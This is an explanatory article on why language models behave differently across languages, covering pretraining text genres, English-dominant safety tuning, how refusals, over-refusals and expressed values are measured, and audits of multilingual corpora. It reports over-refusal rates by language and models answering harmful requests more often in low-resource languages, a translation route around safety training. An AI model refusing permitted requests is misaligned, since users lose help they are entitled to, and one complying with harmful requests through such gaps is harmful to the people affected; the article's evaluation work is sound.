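# Why language models behave differently across languages: separating the effects of pretraining text from those of English-dominant safety and preference tuning

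## Three reasons a model may behave differently in another language

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large collections of text and generates new text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them in dozens of languages. Their behaviour varies with the language. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in Hausa, or comment more warmly on the same business plan in Hindi than in Russian. Researchers have proposed several causes, which arise at different stages of a model's development and call for different remedies.

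In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in *Claude’s values across models and languages* that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian, even after the researchers controlled for what users were asking about. "Values" here, as defined by Huang, Durmus and colleagues in *Values in the Wild* (2025), are normative considerations that a response states or demonstrates, whether or not the model holds them inwardly.

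Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know which properties of its training data caused the differences, but it offered two conjectures. Some languages have far more data than others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better in those with more. The kinds of text also vary by language. Some languages might be overrepresented in professional writing, which may reflect different values from other text.

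Both conjectures are ambiguous, because a model learns from different material at different stages of training, and "more data" or "more professional writing" could refer to any of it.

### How a model becomes an assistant

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the error. For example, the model learns to assign a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It learns grammar, facts and how people write in the same way.

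Pretraining produces a base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

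Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model is trained on example prompts paired with the desired answers. For example, the prompt "Summarise this letter in two sentences" might be paired with a good two-sentence summary. The model still predicts the next token, but now only on text laid out as a request and a reply.

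Preference tuning comes next. People, or sometimes another model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. One of Lambert's prompts comes from someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells this person to practise and stop overthinking, while a warm one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. If raters mostly choose the warm reply, tuning shifts the model towards warmer replies.

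In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score R. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its training minimises

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the warm reply scores 2 and the blunt one 0, the reward model puts the chance that a rater prefers the warm reply at σ(2), or about 88%. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model on the marked pairs directly.

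A reward model trained only on English comparisons learns what raters like in English. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers and almost entirely English data.

Developers have since expanded post-training and now also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. But training is still divided into pretraining and post-training. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as the result of pretraining on large, diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training.

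Tuning took far less computation than pretraining in InstructGPT's day. Türkoğlu gives 3,640 units of computation for pretraining GPT-3 and about 65 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. The 2023 paper *LIMA* concluded from the strong effect of small tuning sets that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly selects a format for its answers. If so, a lasting difference in values between languages would more likely come from pretraining. Lambert disagrees, arguing that post-training on enough data can change behaviour well beyond style. Its share of the computation has also been rising. So the relative size of the stages is not enough to tell whether a difference between languages comes from pretraining or tuning.

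### What genre means

Genre is the kind of text a document is, such as a news report, a forum thread, a recipe or a sermon. Linguists more often call it register. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) defines registers as "situationally characterized text varieties", meaning that they are distinguished by the situation in which they are written. For example, an advertiser addresses strangers and wants a sale, while a forum member answers a particular person and may joke or quarrel. The situation tends to shape the writer's vocabulary, politeness and willingness to admit doubt.

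*Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) applies a widely used genre scheme to web pages in English, Finnish, French and Swedish. The scheme has eight main classes: narrative (which includes news), informational description, opinion, interactive discussion, instructions, informational persuasion, lyrical text and transcribed speech. A page with traits of several classes gets several labels, and some pages have no clear genre.

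A text's topic is a separate property from its genre. A vaccine may be the subject of a news report, a clinic leaflet, an advertisement or an angry comment thread. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled a large web corpus by topic and by format, a category close to genre that covers a page's style, intent and venue. On a scale from 0, where topic and format are independent, to 1, where each determines the other, the overlap was about 0.10. When an algorithm grouped the pages by similarity instead, the groups followed topic much more closely than format. An auditor who relies on automatic clustering may therefore get a good picture of the topics in a language's text but miss its formats.

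Political slant is separate from genre and topic, because two newspapers can report the same election from opposite sides. If most of the newspapers available in a language support the same government, pretraining on them may lead a model to repeat that government's positions in that language.

Documents also differ in quality, meaning roughly whether they are worth learning from. Quality is distinct from genre, since a forum thread can be better than an encyclopedia article. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because developers filter web text for quality, and Wettig and colleagues found that such filters also change the mix of topics and formats. A developer who filters English strictly but Bengali loosely, because Bengali text is scarce, may unintentionally give the two languages different mixes of genres.

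### The three explanations

The *genre explanation* is that a model behaves differently across languages because its pretraining text differs in genre between them. Suppose a corpus drew its Hindi mostly from personal blogs and its Russian mostly from technical manuals. The model might then write in a friendlier tone in Hindi and a drier one in Russian, regardless of how much text it was trained on in each language.

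The *pretraining-quantity explanation* is that some languages have too little pretraining text of any genre. A model that has seen very little Igbo may not recognise that a request in Igbo is dangerous, or may not understand the request.

The *tuning-coverage explanation* is that few safety and preference examples are in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) describes most safety data as centred on English or Chinese. The explanation also requires cross-lingual transfer to be incomplete, meaning that a change trained in English appears only partly in languages that had no such training. If transfer were perfect, English-only tuning would leave no gap.

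More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and differences in refusals may have a different main cause from differences in warmth. The quantity and coverage explanations also overlap, since transfer from English may fail in a language because the model learned so little of it in pretraining. If English safety training did not carry over to Igbo, that result alone would not show whether the cause was too little Igbo in pretraining or too little in safety training.

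Anthropic's conjecture about abundant data could thus be a version of either the quantity or the coverage explanation. Its conjecture about professional writing matches the genre explanation if that writing is in the pretraining text. If it is in the tuning examples, the cause is instead a difference in what the tuning data contains.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied why models give more harmful answers in low-resource languages, those with little digital text. They concluded that the bottleneck "is rooted in the pretraining stage" and proposed the scarcity of low-resource pretraining text as the cause. They did not examine what kinds of text there were, so their conclusion is not evidence for or against the genre explanation, even though both concern pretraining.

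A model may also behave differently because languages carry different conversational norms, in which case the difference may not be a fault. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be responding to such norms. A reply that sounds suitably direct in one language can sound rude in another, and Yong and colleagues point out that taboos and ideas of what is offensive differ as well. This explanation competes less directly with the others than they do with each other. A model has to learn a norm from some data, so a difference could come from the genre of that data and still be one that speakers want. Differing norms are a much better defence of a warmer tone than of a higher rate of harmful answers.

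Models also do not reliably follow local norms. In The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026), an academic who studies Indonesian society describes a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. The answer, in flawless Indonesian, advised putting one's own preferences first and perhaps cutting off relatives who did not respect one's boundaries. This is one anecdote, but the article reports a similar pattern from questions put to three chatbots. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* covers a study in which researchers in China gave personality questionnaires to five chatbots and compared the scores with survey data from people in the United States, China and France. No model fully matched its local group. A change in behavior between languages therefore does not by itself show that a model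 has adapted to the people who speak them.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell the explanations apart if they can examine the base model or choose the training data. For each explanation, the table lists the results they would expect if it were the only cause. "Balanced data" means tuning data with the same number of comparable examples in every language.

| Explanation | Base model | After tuning in the target language | After tuning on balanced data | Two languages with equal amounts of text but different genres |
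|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Tone and values already differ between languages | The tuned behaviour improves; old habits may survive where the examples do not reach | Every language shifts, but part of the original difference remains | They behave differently |
| Pretraining quantity | The model understands less in languages with little text | Little improvement | Languages with plenty of text improve more, so the gap stays or widens | They behave alike |
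| Tuning coverage | No gap in the behaviours that tuning teaches | The gap closes or nearly closes | The gap closes or nearly closes | They behave alike if their tuning data is equal too |

The base-model column is the easiest to misread. Base models have not yet learned to refuse, so they may give harmful answers at a similar rate in every language. A gap in refusals can then appear only after tuning, even if the tuning data did not cause it. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern and traced the gap to pretraining, because balanced tuning data did not remove it. They argue that having too little pretraining text in a language leaves the model less able to learn from the tuning examples. Tone and expressed values are easier to look for in a base model than refusals are, since any continuation of a text has a tone.

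Researchers often make tuning data that is balanced across languages by machine-translating English examples, and machine translation tends to be worst in the languages with the least text. If tuning in Hausa then achieves little, the model may know too little Hausa, or the Hausa examples may be bad.

Without access to the training, a researcher has to compare languages as they are, and the likely causes of a difference tend to occur together. A language with few writers online supplies little text for pretraining. It usually also has few people whom a company can hire to rate answers, and too few paying customers to justify hiring them. English has plenty of text, raters and customers. Before Shen and colleagues trained any models themselves, they had only GPT-4's answers to go on, and could only suggest that data was short for both pretraining and tuning. The questionnaire study had a similar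 limit. Digital Trends reports that the researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or the way the models interpreted the translated statements.

If a model behaves differently in two languages that both have plenty of text, such as Russian and Spanish, a shortage of pretraining text is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could still be genre, tuning data or conversational norms, all of which may differ between the two languages. Outsiders usually cannot check the first two because, as The Jakarta Post notes, the makers of the major commercial models do not publish a breakdown of their training data by language.

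## Measuring refusals, tone and values in several languages

A researcher has to show that a model behaves differently in two languages before explaining why. The usual way to measure refusals is to give the model the same harmful requests in each language and count the different kinds of answer. In 2023, separate teams led by Yue Deng and Zheng-Xin Yong did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Both found that it gave harmful answers more often to requests in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues then tested nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, and separated two problems that a count of harmful answers combines.

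### Telling a refusal from a misunderstanding

Shen and colleagues ran a set of harmful English requests through a translation model, gave the results to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 also acted as the judge and sorted each answer into one of three classes. A harmful answer engages with the request and supplies harmful content. A harmless answer recognises the intent and refuses. An irrelevant answer is nonsense or misses the request altogether, for example by repeating the prompt. The researchers then calculated two rates:

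harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers / all answers)

In Hausa, GPT-4 had a following rate of 76% and a harmful rate of 32%. Out of 100 requests, 24 got irrelevant answers. Of the other 76, about 24 (32%) got harmful answers and about 52 got refusals. In Chinese, the following rate was 100% and the harmful rate was 0%, so GPT-4 understood and refused every request.

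The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers because misunderstanding a request is not the same as refusing it. If a researcher counted every answer without harmful content as safe, a model that produced only gibberish would get a perfect score. By that measure, GPT-4 would look safe in Hausa 76% of the time, although it refused only 52% of the time.

Misunderstandings can even change which of two languages looks safer. GPT-4's harmful rate was 28% in Kamba, a language of Kenya, and 26% in Armenian, while its following rate was 65% in Kamba and 82% in Armenian. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests that got a harmful answer, about 18% in Kamba and 21% in Armenian. By that measure GPT-4 looks safer in Kamba, but only because it misunderstood more than a third of the requests in that language.

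The share of all requests is the better guide to how much harmful text people can get out of a model, while the harmful rate is better for finding out whether safety training carried over. But comparing harmful rates across languages may not be quite fair, because the 76 requests that GPT-4 understood in Hausa may have been simpler than the full set of 100 in Chinese. It would be better to compare only the requests that the model understood in both languages.

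The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was far too large for this to explain. In Shen and colleagues' table, the harmful rate averages 30% and the following rate 74% across the nine low-resource languages, compared with about 1% and nearly 100% across the nine high-resource languages. (The paper's introduction gives the low-resource averages as 35% and 80%, which do not match the table.)

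### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would be useless, but it would have a harmful rate of 0% and a following rate of 100%, the same scores GPT-4 got in Chinese. Researchers therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how psychologists measure unconscious bias.

Anthropic reports both kinds of result in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks them down by language:

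| Language | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |

Opus 4.6 had its worst result on harmful requests in English, the opposite of what one would expect if safety training worked best in English. Its best result was in Arabic, but in Arabic and Hindi it also refused harmless requests about three times as often as in English. It seems to have been more likely to refuse in general in those languages, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

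These differences are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest of them. The card gives margins of error only for all seven languages together, 0.05 points on harmful requests and 0.07 on harmless ones. If the prompts were divided evenly among the languages, the margin for each would be roughly 0.2 points or less. English and Arabic differ by more than 0.7 points in both columns.

The ranking of languages by safety also depends on the model, even among models from the same developer. In the same tests, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on harmful requests in English, at 98.60%, and worst in Korean, at 97.09%. Its over-refusal rate was below 0.15% in every language.

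Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, defines the harmless rate as the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the harm. An irrelevant answer would therefore count as harmless, so the rate is not simply the reverse of Shen and colleagues' harmful rate. The difference probably matters little for a recent model in French or Korean, but it could matter a good deal in Hausa or Igbo, neither of which is among Anthropic's seven languages.

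The Fable 5.1 card reports only combined results for its seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, it gave harmless answers to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Combined results can hide differences between languages. If all seven counted equally, an average of 94.67% could come from six languages at about 97% and one at 80%. In the Opus 4.6 results, the system prompt made a much larger difference than language did, so a comparison between languages has to use the same set-up in each.

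### Gaps in other models

Small open-weight models show safety gaps even between well-resourced European languages. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian, and found that most were less safe in Italian. Shen and colleagues had found a harmful rate of only 1% for GPT-4 in Italian. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the size of a gap depends on the model as well as the language.

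A single rate for each language can also hide differences between categories of harm. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) ran 39 models on 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and labelled the prompts by category. A workshop version of the paper reports that Llama 3.2 was especially unsafe in Italian on requests about tax crime.

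Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives more recent figures for low-resource languages, though the company sells data services to AI developers and so has an interest in the problem. In the most vulnerable group of models, the rate of unsafe answers was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in low-resource languages than in English. In a more moderate group, it was about 15 points higher. The company found that a language's usual word order, such as whether the verb comes before or after the object, had no meaningful effect. At least some models therefore still had large gaps between languages two years after the first tests of GPT-4.

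### Measuring expressed values in real conversations

Tone is harder to count than refusals because a request for advice has no single correct answer. In the July 2026 study that found Claude warmer in Hindi than in Russian, Anthropic analysed 309,815 real Claude.ai conversations in which the user had set a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The sample had roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language, covering three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

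The researchers began with the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had identified in earlier conversations. They manually merged values with similar meanings, which left 339. A Claude model then read each conversation and marked whether each of the 339 values appeared in Claude's replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

Comparing languages on 339 separate values would be unwieldy, so the researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds items which tend to occur together. Replies marked as warm, for example, were often also marked as encouraging and less often as rigorous. Warmth and encouragement therefore went at one end of an axis and rigor at the other. The more a reply expressed the values at one end relative to those at the other, the further it sat towards that end. This produced four axes:

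| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
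| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses varied most between languages in warmth and rigor, a good deal in candor and execution, and less on the other two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more humor and polite language and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. In Dutch, it admitted its errors more readily.

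Claude might be warmer in Hindi than in Russian only because Hindi speakers ask for emotional support more often. Anthropic therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. These controls can't remove the effects of unmeasured differences, and Anthropic notes that age, profession, region and subtler aspects of a user's style may also affect Claude's replies.

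Controlling for the user's values may also remove too much. If people conventionally write more warmly in one language and Claude responds with similar warmth, that warmth is part of how Claude behaves in that language, but the control would remove some of it. The study therefore measures the difference that remains after accounting for Claude's response to the user's values, and users may experience a larger difference.

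The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. It is not the share of Claude's behaviour that language accounts for. Languages may also differ in the other 85%, which the axes don't capture.

The differences between averages are small compared with the differences between individual conversations. In Anthropic's comparison of three of its models, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth on the warmth axis, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 conversation about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A difference this small would be hard to notice in one conversation but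 could still matter over millions.

More warmth tended to come with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but the traits paired on two other axes were not strict opposites. The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could occur in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. Claude's lean towards execution in Indonesian therefore does not necessarily mean that it was less honest about its uncertainty there.

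Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also assigned the labels. If it rates ordinary Hindi as warmer than ordinary Russian, its labels could show a difference between languages that is not in the replies. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation keeps the content roughly constant, so if the labels change with the language, the cause is either the labeller or the translation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic could not rule out some remaining bias.

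In the earlier study by Huang and colleagues, human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This supports the general approach, but labelling could still be less accurate in a few languages despite the high average. Anthropic also says its results match what users and staff say about the models, such as that Sonnet 4.6 is warm. The Decoder notes that this is not an independent check. It also concerns differences between models, and there is no similar body of opinion about whether Claude is warmer in Hindi than in Russian.

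### Putting survey questions to models

Another way to compare values is to give a model the same multiple-choice questions in several languages, which removes any difference between users. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) used 63 questions from two established surveys of human values, the World Values Survey and the Hofstede Values Survey Module. It tested 10 models in 11 languages, with four versions of each question, some of which asked the model to answer from the perspective of a particular culture. It collected 332,640 responses, or 12 for every combination of model, question, language and version.

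The language of the question changed the answers but did not make the models resemble that language's speakers. In every language, the answers were closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Asking a model to take a country's perspective brought it closer to that country's survey results than using the country's language did. Combining the two worked no better than asking for the perspective in English. These results, like the questionnaire study of five chatbots, suggest that models do not reliably adapt to local values, at least on the subjects such surveys cover.

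Some of the variation between languages could come from the question format. Language models sometimes favour whichever answer is listed first, and they may change their answer when a question is paraphrased or preceded by irrelevant text. If reordering the options changes an answer as much as translating the question does, the change after translation is not evidence of a difference in values.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, dealt with this by varying the order of the answers, the symbols that label them and even the last character of the prompt. They tested over thirty models on questions from a European values survey, using human translations in eight languages. Larger models with post-training were more consistent overall, but consistency varied greatly between questions, from some where every model gave the same answer in every variation to others where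 the answers were split. All the consistent tuned models also answered differently depending on the language, but only on certain questions.

The two studies measured different things, so the apparently more limited effect here is hard to compare with the one Anthropic found. A survey records which position a model chooses when it has to choose one, while Anthropic recorded how Claude treated people who wanted help. A model could give the same answer about the importance of family in Hindi and Russian and still praise a business plan more in Hindi. Survey results are therefore weak evidence about tone, but better evidence about whether a model takes different positions on a subject, since the question is the same each time.

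### Checking for false gaps

A measured gap may come from the test instead of the model, and translation is an obvious source of error. Shen and colleagues used machine translation to put requests into Hausa and to translate the answers back, so either step could introduce mistakes. A garbled request could lead to an irrelevant answer even if GPT-4 would have understood a Hausa speaker's own wording. A translation that lost the dangerous part of a request could make GPT-4 look safer than it was. If a clear refusal came back as nonsense, the judge might class it as irrelevant. Translation errors may therefore explain some of the 24 irrelevant answers in Hausa.

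The best remedy is to have speakers of each language write or correct the translations. For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, first-language speakers edited all the translated questions. A cheaper check is to translate the Hausa requests back into English and give those to the model. If the model refuses them as reliably as the original English requests, the translation has probably preserved their meaning. If they confuse the model in English too, the translation probably caused the confusion.

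The judge can also make mistakes, and it may make them more often in some languages than in others. This matters most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.2% of requests in each of two languages. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless answers in one language and 0.8% in the other, the measured rates will be about 0.3% and 1.0%. That false gap is about as large as the one reported between Arabic and English in the Opus 4.6 card, which may or may not be real. Margins of error don't account for this bias, and a larger sample would not remove it, because the judge would repeat the same mistakes.

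Replacing the grading model can change scores even when the model being tested is the same. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic replaced its grader, Claude Sonnet 4, with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4 had tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale. Opus 4.6 gave more scores in the middle and caught moderate violations that Sonnet 4 might have passed as harmless. Anthropic warned that scores for earlier models might therefore differ from those in earlier cards. If Sonnet 4 was more lenient in some languages than in others, replacing it would also change comparisons between languages.

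Shen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by translating every answer into English before GPT-4 judged it, but that made the judgement depend on the translation. Researchers can instead have the model judge answers in their original language and ask bilingual people to grade a sample from each language. They can use those grades to estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses and how many harmless ones it flags, then correct the rates for these errors. The sample has to include enough harmful answers to measure the misses, so if a model rarely produces any, researchers may need to select some deliberately.

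Differences between users are a problem mainly for studies of real conversations. Anthropic illustrates its results with two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, but the conversations in the sample were about different plans by different people. Researchers could test the example by having bilingual speakers write one plan in both languages, collecting many replies to each version and asking readers to rate them. If Claude were still warmer in Hindi, differences between users could not be the reason. However, a handful of prepared requests would cover far fewer situations than 309,815 conversations do.

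Even an accurate translation may not have the same force in another culture, because taboos and norms of directness differ. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that values surveys in some countries routinely omit certain taboo questions. If a model more often refuses to discuss such a subject in the language of one of those countries, it may be taking more care because the question is more sensitive there.

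To check for this, researchers can ask speakers of each language to rate how polite, serious or offensive the prompts are, and compare only prompts with similar ratings. They can also build prompts from local material. *Mind the Language Gap* (2026), for example, generated safety prompts from categorised pages of the Italian Wikipedia. These prompts can find failures that translated English prompts would miss, so they are better for finding out how safe a model is for the people who use it. But they have no exact counterpart in English, so a higher failure rate in Italian might only mean that the Italian prompts were harder. Translated prompts are therefore better for comparing languages.

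Hindi has different words for "you" depending on the degree of respect, so addressing someone in Hindi means choosing a level of politeness that the English "you" doesn't mark. Anthropic lists polite language among the signs of Claude's warmth in Hindi. If a labeller counts ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, part of the difference in warmth between Hindi and English replies may come from grammar. Hindi speakers could settle this by rating whether Claude's replies are warmer than a Hindi-speaking adviser's would normally be.

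## Finding out what kinds of text each language contributes to pretraining

The genre explanation can be right only if the mix of genres in pretraining text differs between languages. Researchers can check this in open corpora, collections of web text that anyone can download. These hold billions of pages, so they label a small sample by genre by hand and train a classifier to label the rest.

### How a genre classifier works

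Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) assembled 72,504 hand-labelled web pages in 16 languages for *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. Their scheme has nine main classes (the eight that Repo and colleagues used, plus machine-translated text) and 16 subclasses, such as news report, recipe and sales description.

The researchers started from XLM-R, a language model already trained on web text in 100 languages. They added a final layer with one output for each label, then trained the model on labelled pages in English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish. The classifier takes the first 512 tokens of a page as input and gives each label a probability. The page gets every label whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a cooking blog that scores 0.7 for narrative and 0.5 for instructions gets both labels.

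Because XLM-R was pretrained on many languages, some of what it learns about genre from labelled English or Turkish pages carries over to languages without labelled training pages. Henriksson and colleagues measured this transfer with the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds. F1 averaged 77% in the five training languages and 66% in the 11 others, where it ranged from 51% in Japanese to 82% in Urdu. The Japanese and Urdu figures are rough because their test sets had only 100 and 160 pages.

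A score of 77% is close to the level of agreement between people. Pairs of trained annotators reached 78% in French, 80% in Finnish and 84% in Swedish on the same scale. Crowd workers labelled the English pages, and at least three of four workers agreed on only 69% of texts.

Annotators disagree largely because many web pages have no single clear genre. Up to a quarter combine several, and others fit a broad class but none of its subclasses. For example, one page is an appeal to give up meat on Mondays, which is clearly persuasive but is neither a sales pitch nor an editorial. When Henriksson and colleagues removed the 24% of pages with the least certain labels, F1 rose to about 90%. The classifier is therefore fairly reliable on typical news reports and recipes, but much less reliable on pages without a clear genre.

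### Errors that look like differences between languages

A classifier that makes different mistakes in different languages can show a difference in genre that does not exist. Repo and colleagues trained a classifier on English pages, fewer than 3% of which were persuasive, and tested it on French pages. It correctly labelled only 17% of the persuasive French pages and labelled 48% of them informational.

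In the hand-labelled French sample, 24% of pages were persuasive and 21% informational. At the error rates Repo and colleagues measured, the classifier would have labelled about 5% of pages persuasive and 37% informational. An auditor relying on it would have concluded that the French web had far more informational pages than persuasive ones, when advertising and other persuasive pages were slightly more common.

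Labelled pages in the target language fix much of this. A classifier trained on French pages recognised 73% of persuasive French pages. Repo and colleagues needed only about 150 labelled pages in French, 225 in Swedish and 400 in Finnish to beat the classifier trained on tens of thousands of English pages. An auditor who cannot retrain the classifier can still label a few hundred pages, measure the classifier's errors and use them to correct the estimated share of each kind of text.

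Hand labels can also mislead if researchers collect pages differently for each language. Persuasive pages made up 3% of Repo and colleagues' English sample but 17% to 24% of their samples in the other three languages. Most of the English pages came from Google searches, while most of the others came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains more commercial sites. Henriksson and colleagues think such differences in sampling explain most of the contrasts between the languages they studied.

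Annotators' habits may also affect the results. In Laippala, Salmela and colleagues' *Towards better structured and less noisy Web data* (2022), 42% of the Indonesian pages got more than one main label, compared with 8% of the Hindi pages. Indonesian websites may mix genres more often, or the Indonesian annotators may have been more willing to add a second label.

### What audits of open corpora have found

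HPLT, a European research project, publishes some of the largest open corpora with genre labels. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) describes the second version, which covers 193 languages. A classifier labelled 27% of the English pages as informational description, 18% as narrative, 11% as persuasion, 7% as discussion and 5% as opinion. It gave another 24% several labels.

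*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 30 trillion tokens, with genre labels in 104 languages. Narrative was usually the most common genre, mainly because of news reports, but in the larger European languages persuasion tended to equal or exceed it, mainly because of sales pages. This is direct evidence that the mix of genres varies by language. The size of the difference is uncertain because classifiers have tended to miss persuasive text in languages they were not trained on, so some smaller languages may have more sales pages than the labels suggest.

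The evidence on religious text is stronger because it comes from website addresses rather than a classifier. In up to 25 HPLT 3.0 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. If a model's training text in such a language is mostly scripture, it contains few examples of people giving advice, arguing or chatting.

These languages also have little pretraining text overall. If a model behaves oddly in one of them, the cause could be too much scripture or too little text, so the effects of genre and quantity are hard to separate in the languages where genre differs most.

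Wikipedia's share depends heavily on how developers remove duplicates. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages in HPLT 2.0, but in only seven in HPLT 3.0. Version 2.0 removed duplicates only within each web crawl, so the same article could appear once for every crawl that captured it. Version 3.0 removed them across all crawls, except in English, Russian and Chinese, where that would have taken too much computation. A comparison of Russian with Hindi in HPLT 3.0 therefore partly reflects this difference in processing.

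Low-resource corpora also have more basic problems. Burchell and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues for concerns that web corpora contain boilerplate, explicit material and strings that are not language. Some problems persist in HPLT 3.0, where speakers who inspected samples found that most of the "Bosnian" documents were in Serbian. Annotators also disagree about what counts as unnatural text, a category that includes obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator put 34% of documents in this category and another put 1%.

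Counts of machine-translated text are low but probably incomplete. The classifier labelled 3.3% of the English pages in the second version of HPLT as machine-translated. Laippala and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 29 of 1,190 Indonesian pages and 5 of 161 Hindi pages. HPLT had already discarded pages whose code marked them as machine-translated, and Burchell and colleagues note that unmarked machine-generated text is difficult to detect. Good translations are the most likely to go undetected, and they may carry English habits of tone into the other language.

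FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, applies one procedure to every language, so it can be used to check whether such differences come from processing. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label 18 properties of a document, including its type, educational value and commercial bias. They compared the corpus's German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish text and found substantially different profiles. Commercial bias and information density varied most, while educational value was more uniform.

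Idahl and colleagues think the differences probably reflect what people publish in each language. That is plausible, but the same procedure can still affect languages unequally. For example, a rule that discards text without final punctuation would remove good pages in a language written without it. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Idahl and colleagues checked them against another AI model's labels, not human judgements.

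In the same study, models rated 21.4% of German documents taken from PDFs as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% of German web pages in FineWeb-2. A developer who added PDFs in German but not in Finnish could therefore create a difference in quality between the two languages' pretraining text that did not exist between their web pages.

### A worked comparison of Hindi and Chinese

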